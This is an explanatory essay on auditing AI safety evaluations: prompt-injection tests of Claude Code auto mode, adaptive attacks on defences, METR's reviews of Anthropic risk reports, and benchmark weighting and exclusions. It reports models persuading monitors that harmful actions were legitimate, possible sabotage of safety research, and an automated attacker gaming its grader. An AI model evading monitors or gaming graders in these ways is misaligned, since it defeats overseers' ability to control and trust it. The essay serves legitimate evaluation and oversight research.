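Re-running published code can miss failures that depend on randomness. Programmers often fix the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, so that others get exactly the same result. Suppose a safeguard fails for one shuffle in five, but holds for the shuffle used in the published test. Every re-run with that seed will then show it holding, but an attacker who tries ten random shuffles has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of finding one that defeats the safeguard.

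*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple methods still defeat newer defences against fine-tuning.

### No successes in 720 attempts

A test published in August 2026 shows how much a careful count of successful attacks can differ from what a determined attacker achieves. Claude Code can run commands on a user's computer. In its "auto mode", a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous, so that users don't have to approve every step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a prompt-injection test that the company commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

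Zero successes do not imply a success rate of zero. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the 720 attempts were independent, the bound would be about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack on the same task, so they will tend to turn out alike, as Britain's 19 years of high debt did. If all ten runs of a scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 72 independent observations, and the bound would be about 4%. For cases in between, a standard formula gives the effective number of independent attempts as 720 / (1 + 9ρ), where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. A correlation of 0.5 gives 131 attempts and a bound of 2.3%. Because every run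 had the same outcome, ρ cannot be estimated from the results, and 4% is the safer figure.

Both bounds apply only to attacks like the 72 in the sample. Trajectory Labs had optimised those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test. Even with permission checks switched off, they succeeded against the newer Claude models only 0.09% of the time. If all three models faced the full set, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode had almost nothing to block, so the test can't measure how much protection it adds. The same attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the computer, and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer on.

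The same classifier did less well in Anthropic's other tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted attacks designed to find the classifier's weak points into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 7% of them, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. In a study with paid testers, it missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands. These figures don't contradict the zero in the Trajectory Labs test, because they measure the classifier alone, while an attack in that test also had to get past the model. But they suggest that the zero was due in large part to the model and the choice of attacks.

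On 26 August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two versions of a variant succeeded in three and four of five runs respectively. Willison (2026), who considers Rehberger one of the most credible researchers in the field, adds that in a few cases auto mode stopped the agent from halting the harmful code.

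Rehberger warned that these samples were too small to give a general success rate. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. But even 15% is well above the 4% bound, and the exact rate matters little when the question is whether any attack works.

Both results can be correct. Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed collection of attacks succeeded, and repeating its test would probably give 0% again. Rehberger measured how reliably one attack worked after he had developed it for this target. Neither the 0% nor his 60–80% is an estimate of the average attacker's success rate.

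The attack refutes only a broad reading of the commissioned test. Anthropic had written that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and it advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Willison quotes a less guarded remark by an Anthropic employee, that the post should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out.

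### Scarce skill, failed attacks and the need for code

The main practical objection is that few people can do this work well. Carlini co-wrote all three surveys and the open-weight study, so much of the record depends on one researcher and his collaborators. Tramèr and colleagues insisted that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. The best automatic tool of the time had been tried on four of the thirteen defences they attacked, and it only partly broke two that the team broke completely.

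That objection has weakened since. Nasr and colleagues used a few general methods against all twelve defences they tested, and where their automated search succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries. They also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. In the 29 scenarios where they could compare people with the search, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. But of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A company that hires a single tester may well do no better than one that runs a program.

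The attacker's skill also determines how much can be learned from a failed attack. Suppose that half of all defences of some type are weak, and that an expert would break a weak one nine times out of ten but a novice only one time in five. The expert's failure lowers the chance that a defence is weak from 50% to 9%, while the novice's lowers it only to 44%. Outsiders rarely know how skilled the attacker was.

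Attackers can help by showing that their search was working. When Tramèr and colleagues could not push one defence below 37% accuracy, they explained why they thought this was close to its true accuracy. The defence was simple and showed no sign of masking, and doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered accuracy by only one more point. This evidence is not proof, but it is far more useful than reporting only that an attack failed.

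Successful attacks need checking too, because an automated attacker can raise its score by exploiting flaws in the grader instead of breaking the defence. Nasr and colleagues found that one of the attackers they trained had learned to repeat the target phrase many times, which raised its score without testing the defence. They checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

People who favour re-running code can fairly reply that fresh attacks often begin with published code. Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defences, and they used it to work out where each might fail. One paper described its adaptive attack in two incompatible ways, and only the code showed which version the designers had run. For a defence called ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, they first repeated the original attack on two of the designers' trained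 models. This gave them baseline accuracies of 35% and 50%, in line with the paper. They then averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step, and accuracy fell to 15% and 32%.

A fresh attack does not always require code, however. Rehberger attacked a product that anyone can buy. But an outsider re-running the commissioned test would have needed the 72 scenarios, which Trajectory Labs had withheld even from Anthropic.

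## The case for access inside the company

AI companies publish many of their safety results as a sentence or a percentage, with no code that an outsider could run. Outsiders also cannot test some of the companies' defences. Anyone can buy Claude Code and attack it, as Rehberger did, but only people inside a company can test the system that monitors its unreleased models. Supporters of inside access therefore want auditors to have the same access as the company's own risk staff, including access to logs, transcripts, internal tools and colleagues who can answer questions.

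METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, has done much of this work. In one review it found a small counting error like the one in the Reinhart-Rogoff spreadsheet.

### A missing answer in a survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of its tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

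Five of the 16 first answered differently. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's private correspondence, one of the five never directly answered the question. The accurate result was 15 answers putting the chance below 50% and one missing answer.

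Re-running the tally would not have revealed this if someone had already entered the missing answer as a "no". METR learned of it because Anthropic shared details of the follow-up conversations. METR expected the company to correct the report, so it wrote a second review without the complaint. METR (2026) published both versions and recommends the original review, which keeps the error on record.

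The miscount mattered less than the design of the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 employees could have put the chance at 45% and still ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero. Anthropic also followed up only with employees whose answers implied higher risk, so it would not have corrected answers that understated the risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on these employees, though it had only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

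METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research after months of public use.

### Why companies withhold code and test sets

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason clearly covers a collection of working jailbreaks.

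Test designers also worry about leakage. Developers train models on text from the web, which can include test items posted online. A model may then learn to refuse those requests without becoming any safer. Designers can put a canary string in the test file, a unique marker that lets developers filter the file out of the training data, but this works only if every copy keeps the marker and every developer looks for it.

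These reasons apply to some parts of an evaluation much more than to others.

| Part of the evaluation | Could help attackers | Could leak into training | Could reveal trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items and attack prompts | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Attack program | Yes | A little | Sometimes |
| Grader and its rubrics | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Model and its internal settings | Yes | No | Yes |
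| Full transcripts | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Averaging script | No | No | Rarely |

The case for keeping the averaging script secret is weak, because the script contains no harmful requests and usually does little more than count, weight and divide. The script is of limited use without data, but a company could publish it with a table that has one row for each attempt, giving a code number for the test case, the grader's verdict and the reason for any exclusion. Outsiders could then recompute the published rate, look for missing blocks of cases and try other weights. Counting the rows behind Anthropic's 4.4% jailbreak rate would show which of the company's two descriptions of the test set was correct.

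Attackers could use such a table to learn which topics a defence handles badly, so the company might need to replace topic names with arbitrary codes. The table also wouldn't expose a broken attack or a mistaken grader. A table of results for Sabre would have listed thousands of failed attacks without showing that the program was stepping in the wrong direction. An auditor has to see the attack code to find that kind of fault, and the company has stronger reasons to keep that code secret.

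Companies can at least separate the software that runs a test from the test itself. METR (2026) has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations, as open source. But Irene Solaiman of the AI platform Hugging Face pointed out that a complete re-run may also require the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). She added that the software around a model can change the result so much that a weaker model outperforms a stronger one. An auditor who receives the model without that software may therefore be testing a different system from the one the company uses.

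### What auditors may see, run and publish

Until the autumn of 2026, outside reviewers mostly worked from documents. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's own assessment had missed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a wider pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

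On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. The fullest account is a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools and systems, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessment team has. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

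Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three levels:

| Level | What evaluators may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What a narrow investigation needs, as Anthropic decides | Findings that Anthropic has approved |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | Findings without approval, though Anthropic can remove information in agreed categories |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what the company's own risk staff see, including training and safeguards in operation | Much the same as at level 2 |

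At levels 2 and 3, Anthropic cannot block publication, but it has the final say on whether a passage falls into one of the agreed categories. METR may state publicly what access it actually had. The terms are less specific about running evaluations. Access to internal tools may well allow METR to execute evaluation code, but that is not a guaranteed right to re-run any evaluation that a public claim depends on.

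The team does not normally see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (their internal design). Anthropic says that evaluators also work with its competitors, and that a leak of the architecture would be damaging, while the architecture is seldom relevant to risk. Staff can approve an exception when it is relevant.

Leaks are a reasonable concern. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. For its most sensitive work, it shares information about unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who use codenames.

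Other evaluators have less access. In July, SecureBio, which works on biological security, published a pilot review of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February report. It received the unedited report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Apollo Research has announced a pilot at OpenAI that it describes as a step towards embedded evaluation (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*).

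Six AI companies also made a broader promise in late September, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

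### METR's review of October 2026

Five days after Anthropic's announcement, METR published a review of the misalignment section of the company's August risk report. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had begun under the older terms, without employee-like access, and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

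Anthropic had concluded that, as of 15 July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The reviewers agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and they did not think the company's methods would reliably have revealed a higher risk.

Part of the dispute was about Anthropic's use of a benchmark of covert abilities to judge whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. The reviewers considered the benchmark a poor substitute for testing evasion itself, because it left out tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models had since used such tactics in real incidents. Re-running the benchmark would have reproduced the score without revealing that these tactics were missing.

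The internal report also contained examples, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, of worrying behaviour by models and how the monitoring had responded. According to 春夏冬, these examples led the reviewers to think that two routes by which a model might sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers urged Anthropic to publish four of the withheld items and to have people attack the monitoring system from end to end.

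This is good evidence for inside access, since a careful reader of the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. But it is not an example of auditing evaluation code. The reviewers ran at least one experiment of their own, and improved its method in response to Anthropic's feedback. They had only a written report from the company, so they evidently did not re-run Anthropic's evaluations. If a broken grader or a missing block of cases had distorted a figure in that report, the reviewers would probably have repeated the mistake.

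METR had much deeper access for its next assessment, which was about how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

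This time readers could see much less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

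The two cases suggest a trade-off between deeper access and outside scrutiny, because an auditor who sees more secrets will have more evidence that nobody else can check. They don't prove that deeper access always leads to heavier redaction, since research speed is unusually sensitive commercially.

### What the law requires

The European Union's rules on advanced AI come closer than the other main ones to requiring reproducible evaluations. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods and document their adversarial testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, issued in July 2025, offers one voluntary way to show compliance.

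The code's chapter on safety and security asks signatories to make their evaluations reproducible, meaning that the same data, code and conditions should give consistent results. A company can support a claim of reproducibility by having an independent party reproduce its results, or by securely giving its evaluation data and code to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. It does not have to publish its evaluation code.

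Signatories must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least about as safe as one already assessed or an early search has found nobody suitable. They should include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in their reports to the AI Office. Five samples can show what a test looked like, but they are of little use for checking an attack's success rate. If an attack succeeds in 5% of attempts, there is only a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) that the five samples will include a success. Under the AI Act, the Commission can go further by evaluating a model itself and requesting access to it, including to source code.

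California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The act does not require them to let an evaluator re-run anything. Developers may redact trade secrets and security information, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

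The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. The governor then negotiated a version that follows California's law more closely. The act is due to take effect in January 2027.

### How the arrangements compare with the spreadsheet

The decisive file in the economics case was also private. Reinhart sent it on request to a student she did not know, and left him free to publish. Embedded access can give METR private files too, though not necessarily the same freedom to publish. It may go further than Reinhart did, because METR can question the people who made the files. In the earlier reviews, METR often received summaries instead of the original records.

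The AI arrangements fall short because they restrict who can request access and what evaluators can publish. Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and a doctoral student who could not reproduce one of its figures would have no similar way to get access. Herndon and his colleagues could print the faulty formula and the missing country-years, so readers could check the correction themselves. If they had been allowed to report only that the average was too low, with the reasons kept confidential, readers would have had to choose whom to believe.

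Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, makes a similar argument in general terms in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She says evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge whether the evaluators did a good job. Otherwise, companies could choose overly friendly evaluators without anyone noticing. She admits that METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face shared neither its prompts nor its code, though it included an appendix on methods.

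In 2024, before embedded access began, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues pointed out in *HELM Safety* that the wider research community could not corroborate the tests that METR, Apollo Research and others had run on unreleased models.

### Independence, payment and selective disclosure

Anthropic argues that publishing everything would help attackers and competitors, so trusted outsiders should examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. This is more credible because METR has the right to say whether redactions affected its findings, so readers at least know when something important is missing. Still, the company decides what falls into the protected categories, and it has a commercial interest in that decision.

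Preparing files for an outsider can be useful even before the outsider reads them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts their own search had missed, and with it a fourth incident.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can act as a check at all, arguing that it is too close to the company, that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it holds. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to recuse itself.

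Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. The METR team works under an enforceable contract and separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and runs on donations, although AI companies also give it access to models and free usage. These measures guard fairly well against financial conflicts of interest, but less well against bias from friendship or fear of losing access.

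Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits what the evaluators can see, but bank examiners act under public authority and a bank cannot remove them, whereas Anthropic let METR in voluntarily. Six people also can't check every evaluation at a company that produces hundreds of millions of transcripts, so much depends on who chooses the ones they examine.

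Payment is a more obvious problem with Accenture, whose work Anthropic funds directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source exists yet. It is also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, in which the evaluators would fund their own work. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims by 15 December 2026 to propose ways for governments to back such evaluators, covering who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent.

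## When an exclusion or a weight is an error

Reinhart and Rogoff conceded the formula error immediately, but they never accepted that their exclusions or weights were wrong. Auditors of AI evaluations will likewise find that reading the code settles some disputes at once and only clarifies what others are about.

### Mistakes and choices

Code is plainly wrong when it does something its authors didn't intend or contradicts what they reported. The formula that left out five countries was an error in this sense. A deliberate exclusion is harder to judge, because code that drops a row looks the same whether the researcher doubted the data or disliked the result, and researchers seldom write down the reason.

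An auditor can check whether the paper mentions the exclusion, whether the same rule removed every similar case, and whether the main result holds when the excluded data are restored. The exclusion of post-war years in the Reinhart-Rogoff paper fails all three checks. That is a strong case against the published figure, though it doesn't prove that anyone left the years out to get it.

Weights are even harder to judge than exclusions, because no weighting is neutral. An "unweighted" average still gives equal weight to each unit the program counts, which might be an attempt, a scenario or a type of attack.

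### One set of results, three success rates

Suppose a company tests a defence with two families of attack. The first has one scenario, in which the attack always succeeds. The second has sixteen variations on another idea, and the attack fails in all of them. Three common ways of weighting the scenarios give very different attack success rates.

| Weight of each scenario | Calculation | Attack success rate |
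|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 ÷ (1 + 16) | 5.9% |
| One over the square root of family size | 1 ÷ (1 + 16 × ¼) | 20% |
| One over family size | 1 ÷ (1 + 16 × 1/16) | 50% |

The 5.9% is the chance that an attack succeeds in a scenario drawn at random from the test set. It would be a fair forecast if real attackers used the second family sixteen times as often as the first, whereas 50% is the forecast if they use both equally often. The 50% is also reasonable if the second family is large only because its variations were easy to write.

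The 20% is a compromise. It would be a forecast only if attackers used the second family four times as often as the first, which probably nobody assumes. The better argument for it is that a tester learns less from sixteen similar scenarios than from sixteen unrelated ones. By the formula used earlier for repeated runs, sixteen similar scenarios are equivalent to 16 ÷ (1 + 15ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them, or four when ρ is 0.2. But the square root implies a different correlation for each family size (one third for a family of four), so it is only a rule of thumb and can't replace measuring the overlap.

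None of the averages describes an attacker who can try both families. That attacker succeeds every time.

The averages can also change when the defence hasn't. If the testers add fifteen rewordings of the attack that works, the equal-weight rate rises from 5.9% to 50%. Weighting by family prevents this, but the rate then depends on how the testers group attacks into families. If they split the sixteen failures into four families of four, the equal-family rate falls from 50% to 20%.

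Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured the same effect in rankings of AI models. They collected scores on 148 benchmarks and then added copies of existing ones. The complete copies moved models by an average of 1.95 places under equal weighting, but by only 0.63 places when benchmarks with similar descriptions shared their weight. Sharing weight could backfire when models had scores on different benchmarks, because a model with a score on only one of several similar benchmarks received just a fraction of the group's weight. Lin and Lin fixed this by computing the weights separately for each model.

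They also used the rankings to predict results on benchmarks they had held back, and the two weightings did almost equally well, so the data gave no reason to call either one wrong. Choosing between them requires deciding what the average is for.

### METR's time horizons

The best-documented real case comes from METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. It involves the same kind of statistical choices, though it concerns what AI models can do rather than how well a defence holds. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

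METR uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software, from about 80 families of between one and 20 similar tasks. Each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The program searches for the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size, as in the 20% example.

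Until 3 March 2026 the program was in fact maximising something slightly different:

10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. Subtracting β² penalises steep curves, so every curve came out a little flatter than the data warranted. This exaggerates the horizon for a strong model. Because the model succeeds at most of the tasks, the data fix the upper part of its curve, and the 50% point depends on how fast the curve falls after that. Under METR's formula, the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. If that length is 2 hours, the horizon is 8 hours when β is 1 and 11.3 hours when β is 0.8. In a real fit the 80% point also moves, but the horizon still gets longer.

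Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The change log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records the removal as the correction of a "regularization mistake", regularisation being the usual name for such a penalty. Such penalties are respectable in statistics, but this one, by METR's account, pulled the slopes towards zero without good reason. Pulling them towards their average would have made more sense. The curves that best predicted results on held-back families gave every model the same slope.

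METR's analysis code is public, but re-running the old version would have reproduced the inflated horizons. A careful reader would have found a setting of 10, but would have had to change it to learn that it affected the results.

After the correction, METR tried other choices that seemed just as reasonable.

| Change | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Drop the family weights | Under 10% |
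| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | Down 10–15% |
| Use another type of curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Count only private tasks | Mostly within 5–10%, but down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Perhaps down 30%, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

The type of curve matters much more here than the weights, which hardly matter, though an auditor might have picked them out first. METR's curve gives models almost no chance of failing very short tasks, but real models occasionally do fail them, and the program can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve. METR showed this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered data showed better performance.

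Reading the code can't settle whether the exclusion that cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% is an error. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Without them, the horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Leaving them out would be a correction if Opus 4.6 had trained on them. But Anthropic told METR that it had not, and the model seems to be unusually good at the type of optimisation problem that accounts for most of the gap. If so, leaving them out discards real ability.

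Most of these alternatives give results within METR's published margins of error, which are often a factor of two in each direction. METR thinks the selection of tasks matters more than any choice in the analysis. In January 2026 it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised others. The horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, mostly because of the new task set and random variation between runs. The estimated doubling time for horizons, counting models since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. METR removed or revised tasks for sensible reasons, such as confusing instructions or faulty scoring, but it acknowledged having no rigid criteria for selecting them.

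### What outsiders found in METR's data

METR also publishes its data, and several people have reanalysed it. *How to game the METR plot* uses METR's task list to count the tasks that take a person between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025, and finds 14. The small number of tasks is a strong criticism that required no statistics.

In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) replaced METR's curve with one that assumes only that success doesn't rise as tasks get longer. The overall trend barely changed, with horizons doubling every 130 days instead of 121. The estimates for individual models changed much more. GPT-5's horizon came out at 1.8 hours, about half of METR's January estimate. The choice of curve therefore matters much more for a safety decision that relies on a particular model's horizon than for estimating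 how fast models are improving.

Forecasts are less robust than the trend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth patterns to the data, and all four match the past equally well. If growth is steadily exponential, models would reach a horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033. If growth is accelerating, they would reach it between mid-2028 and early 2032. The post also argues that METR's 80% horizons are far too long, but most of METR's own alternative curves made them even longer.

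Another reanalysis, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, defines the horizon as the longest task at which a model is more reliable than the human testers. Horizons double every 1.9 months by that measure, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's 50% measure over the same period. This difference is not evidence of an error in METR's work, because the two measures capture different things.

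### 477 tasks out of 500

OpenAI's coding scores are a simpler case of exclusion. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software, and a model solves one by writing a fix that passes hidden tests. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports a score of 54.6% and discloses that OpenAI left out 23 problems whose solutions could not run on its systems. It adds that counting all 23 as failures would lower the score to 52.1%.

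The effect of any such exclusion follows from a short formula. If a share q of the tasks is missing, the model scores s on the rest, and it would have scored r on the missing ones, then

score on all tasks = (1 − q) × s + q × r

With 23 of 500 tasks missing, q is 4.6%. The score is OpenAI's 52.1% if the model fails every missing task (r = 0) and 56.7% if it solves them all (r = 100%), so the true score must be between these two.

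This exclusion is relatively easy to defend. OpenAI listed the 23 tasks by name and gave a reason unrelated to how well the model did. It also kept to the same list, stating when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025 that all its runs used a fixed subset of 477 tasks, so GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 are comparable. But *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gave the new score, 74.9%, without restating it for the full set. If the missing tasks were counted as failures, the score would be about 71.5%. A competitor that scored 73% on all 500 tasks would be behind GPT-5 on the first figure and ahead of it on the second.

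Such comparisons were common. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, notes that Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500. To estimate the effect, it removed the same 16 from another published result, which moved the score from 59.9% to 59.8%. The effect could reach its maximum of 3.2 points only if a model solved every other task and none of those 16.

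Small exclusions are more dangerous in a defence evaluation because the reported rate is often close to zero. Suppose attacks succeed in 1% of the cases a company counts, and 4.6% of cases are missing. If every missing attack had worked, the true rate would be about 5.6%, more than five times the published rate. The reason for an exclusion also needs more scrutiny, because a crash under attack may mean the attack worked, whereas a crash on a coding task is probably just a nuisance.

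The argument over 23 tasks now looks minor, because the tasks that everyone kept were a bigger problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had often failed, and serious faults were found in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. Every leading model examined could also recall details of some tasks or their solutions, which suggests that those tasks had been in the models' training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

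Deleting the 82 tasks would not have corrected the scores. OpenAI had looked for faults only among tasks that a model tended to fail, so removing the faulty ones would raise scores, while most tests that wrongly accept bad solutions would remain. Excluding tasks based on how models performed on them biases the scores, even when every excluded task is broken.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

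### Averages that hide the worst-protected person

An average can be calculated correctly and still be the wrong measure to report. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examines defences meant to stop a model from revealing whose data it was trained on. In the standard attack, membership inference, an attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training set. If the records come from patients at a clinic for a particular disease, a correct guess reveals a diagnosis.

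Researchers usually report the share of training records that the attack identifies while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of records that were not used in training. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, that share was 4% for a model with no special defence. Aerni and colleagues calculated the rate for each photograph, using 20,000 models trained on different random halves of the collection, and found that it was 99.9% for the most exposed photograph.

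A deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame" illustrates the problem. It announces whether one particular person is in the data, which leaves that person no privacy at all, and protects everybody else perfectly. With 50,000 records, the standard measure would rise by at most 0.002 percentage points, and by even less if more well-protected people were added.

Real defences have a milder form of the same fault. One method, data-free knowledge distillation, trains the final model only on artificial images. It was among the most private of the five defences in the study on average, but the second worst for the most vulnerable records, 72.2% of which the attack identified. Across the five defences, leakage for vulnerable records was between twice and more than 50 times the leakage measured on ordinary records.

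Most testers can't train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues propose planting records designed to be as exposed as the worst real ones. For an ordinary classifier, 500 photographs with wrong labels achieved this with only 64 models. The evidence here suggests that these artificial records don't exaggerate the danger to real people, since the most exposed real photographs were also mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, and the planted ones leaked at a similar rate. Choosing the records is a harder problem, because the right ones differ between defences. One defence protected mislabelled photographs fairly well until the testers added a near-copy of each, which raised the attack's success from 13.8% to 52.7%.

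Reporting the worst case means putting all the weight on one record. But a single trained model yields only one guess per record, so getting the 99.9% required a new experiment rather than a reweighting of the original results.

A company needs the average to estimate how many customers a leak would expose, while a customer wants to know about one record. A single faulty test can decide the worst case. If one grader is broken, the worst family in an attack test shows 100% whether or not the defence failed. For a defence, it is sensible to report both the average and the worst family, and to read the transcripts behind the worst family's result.

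### Fixing choices, listing them and combining them

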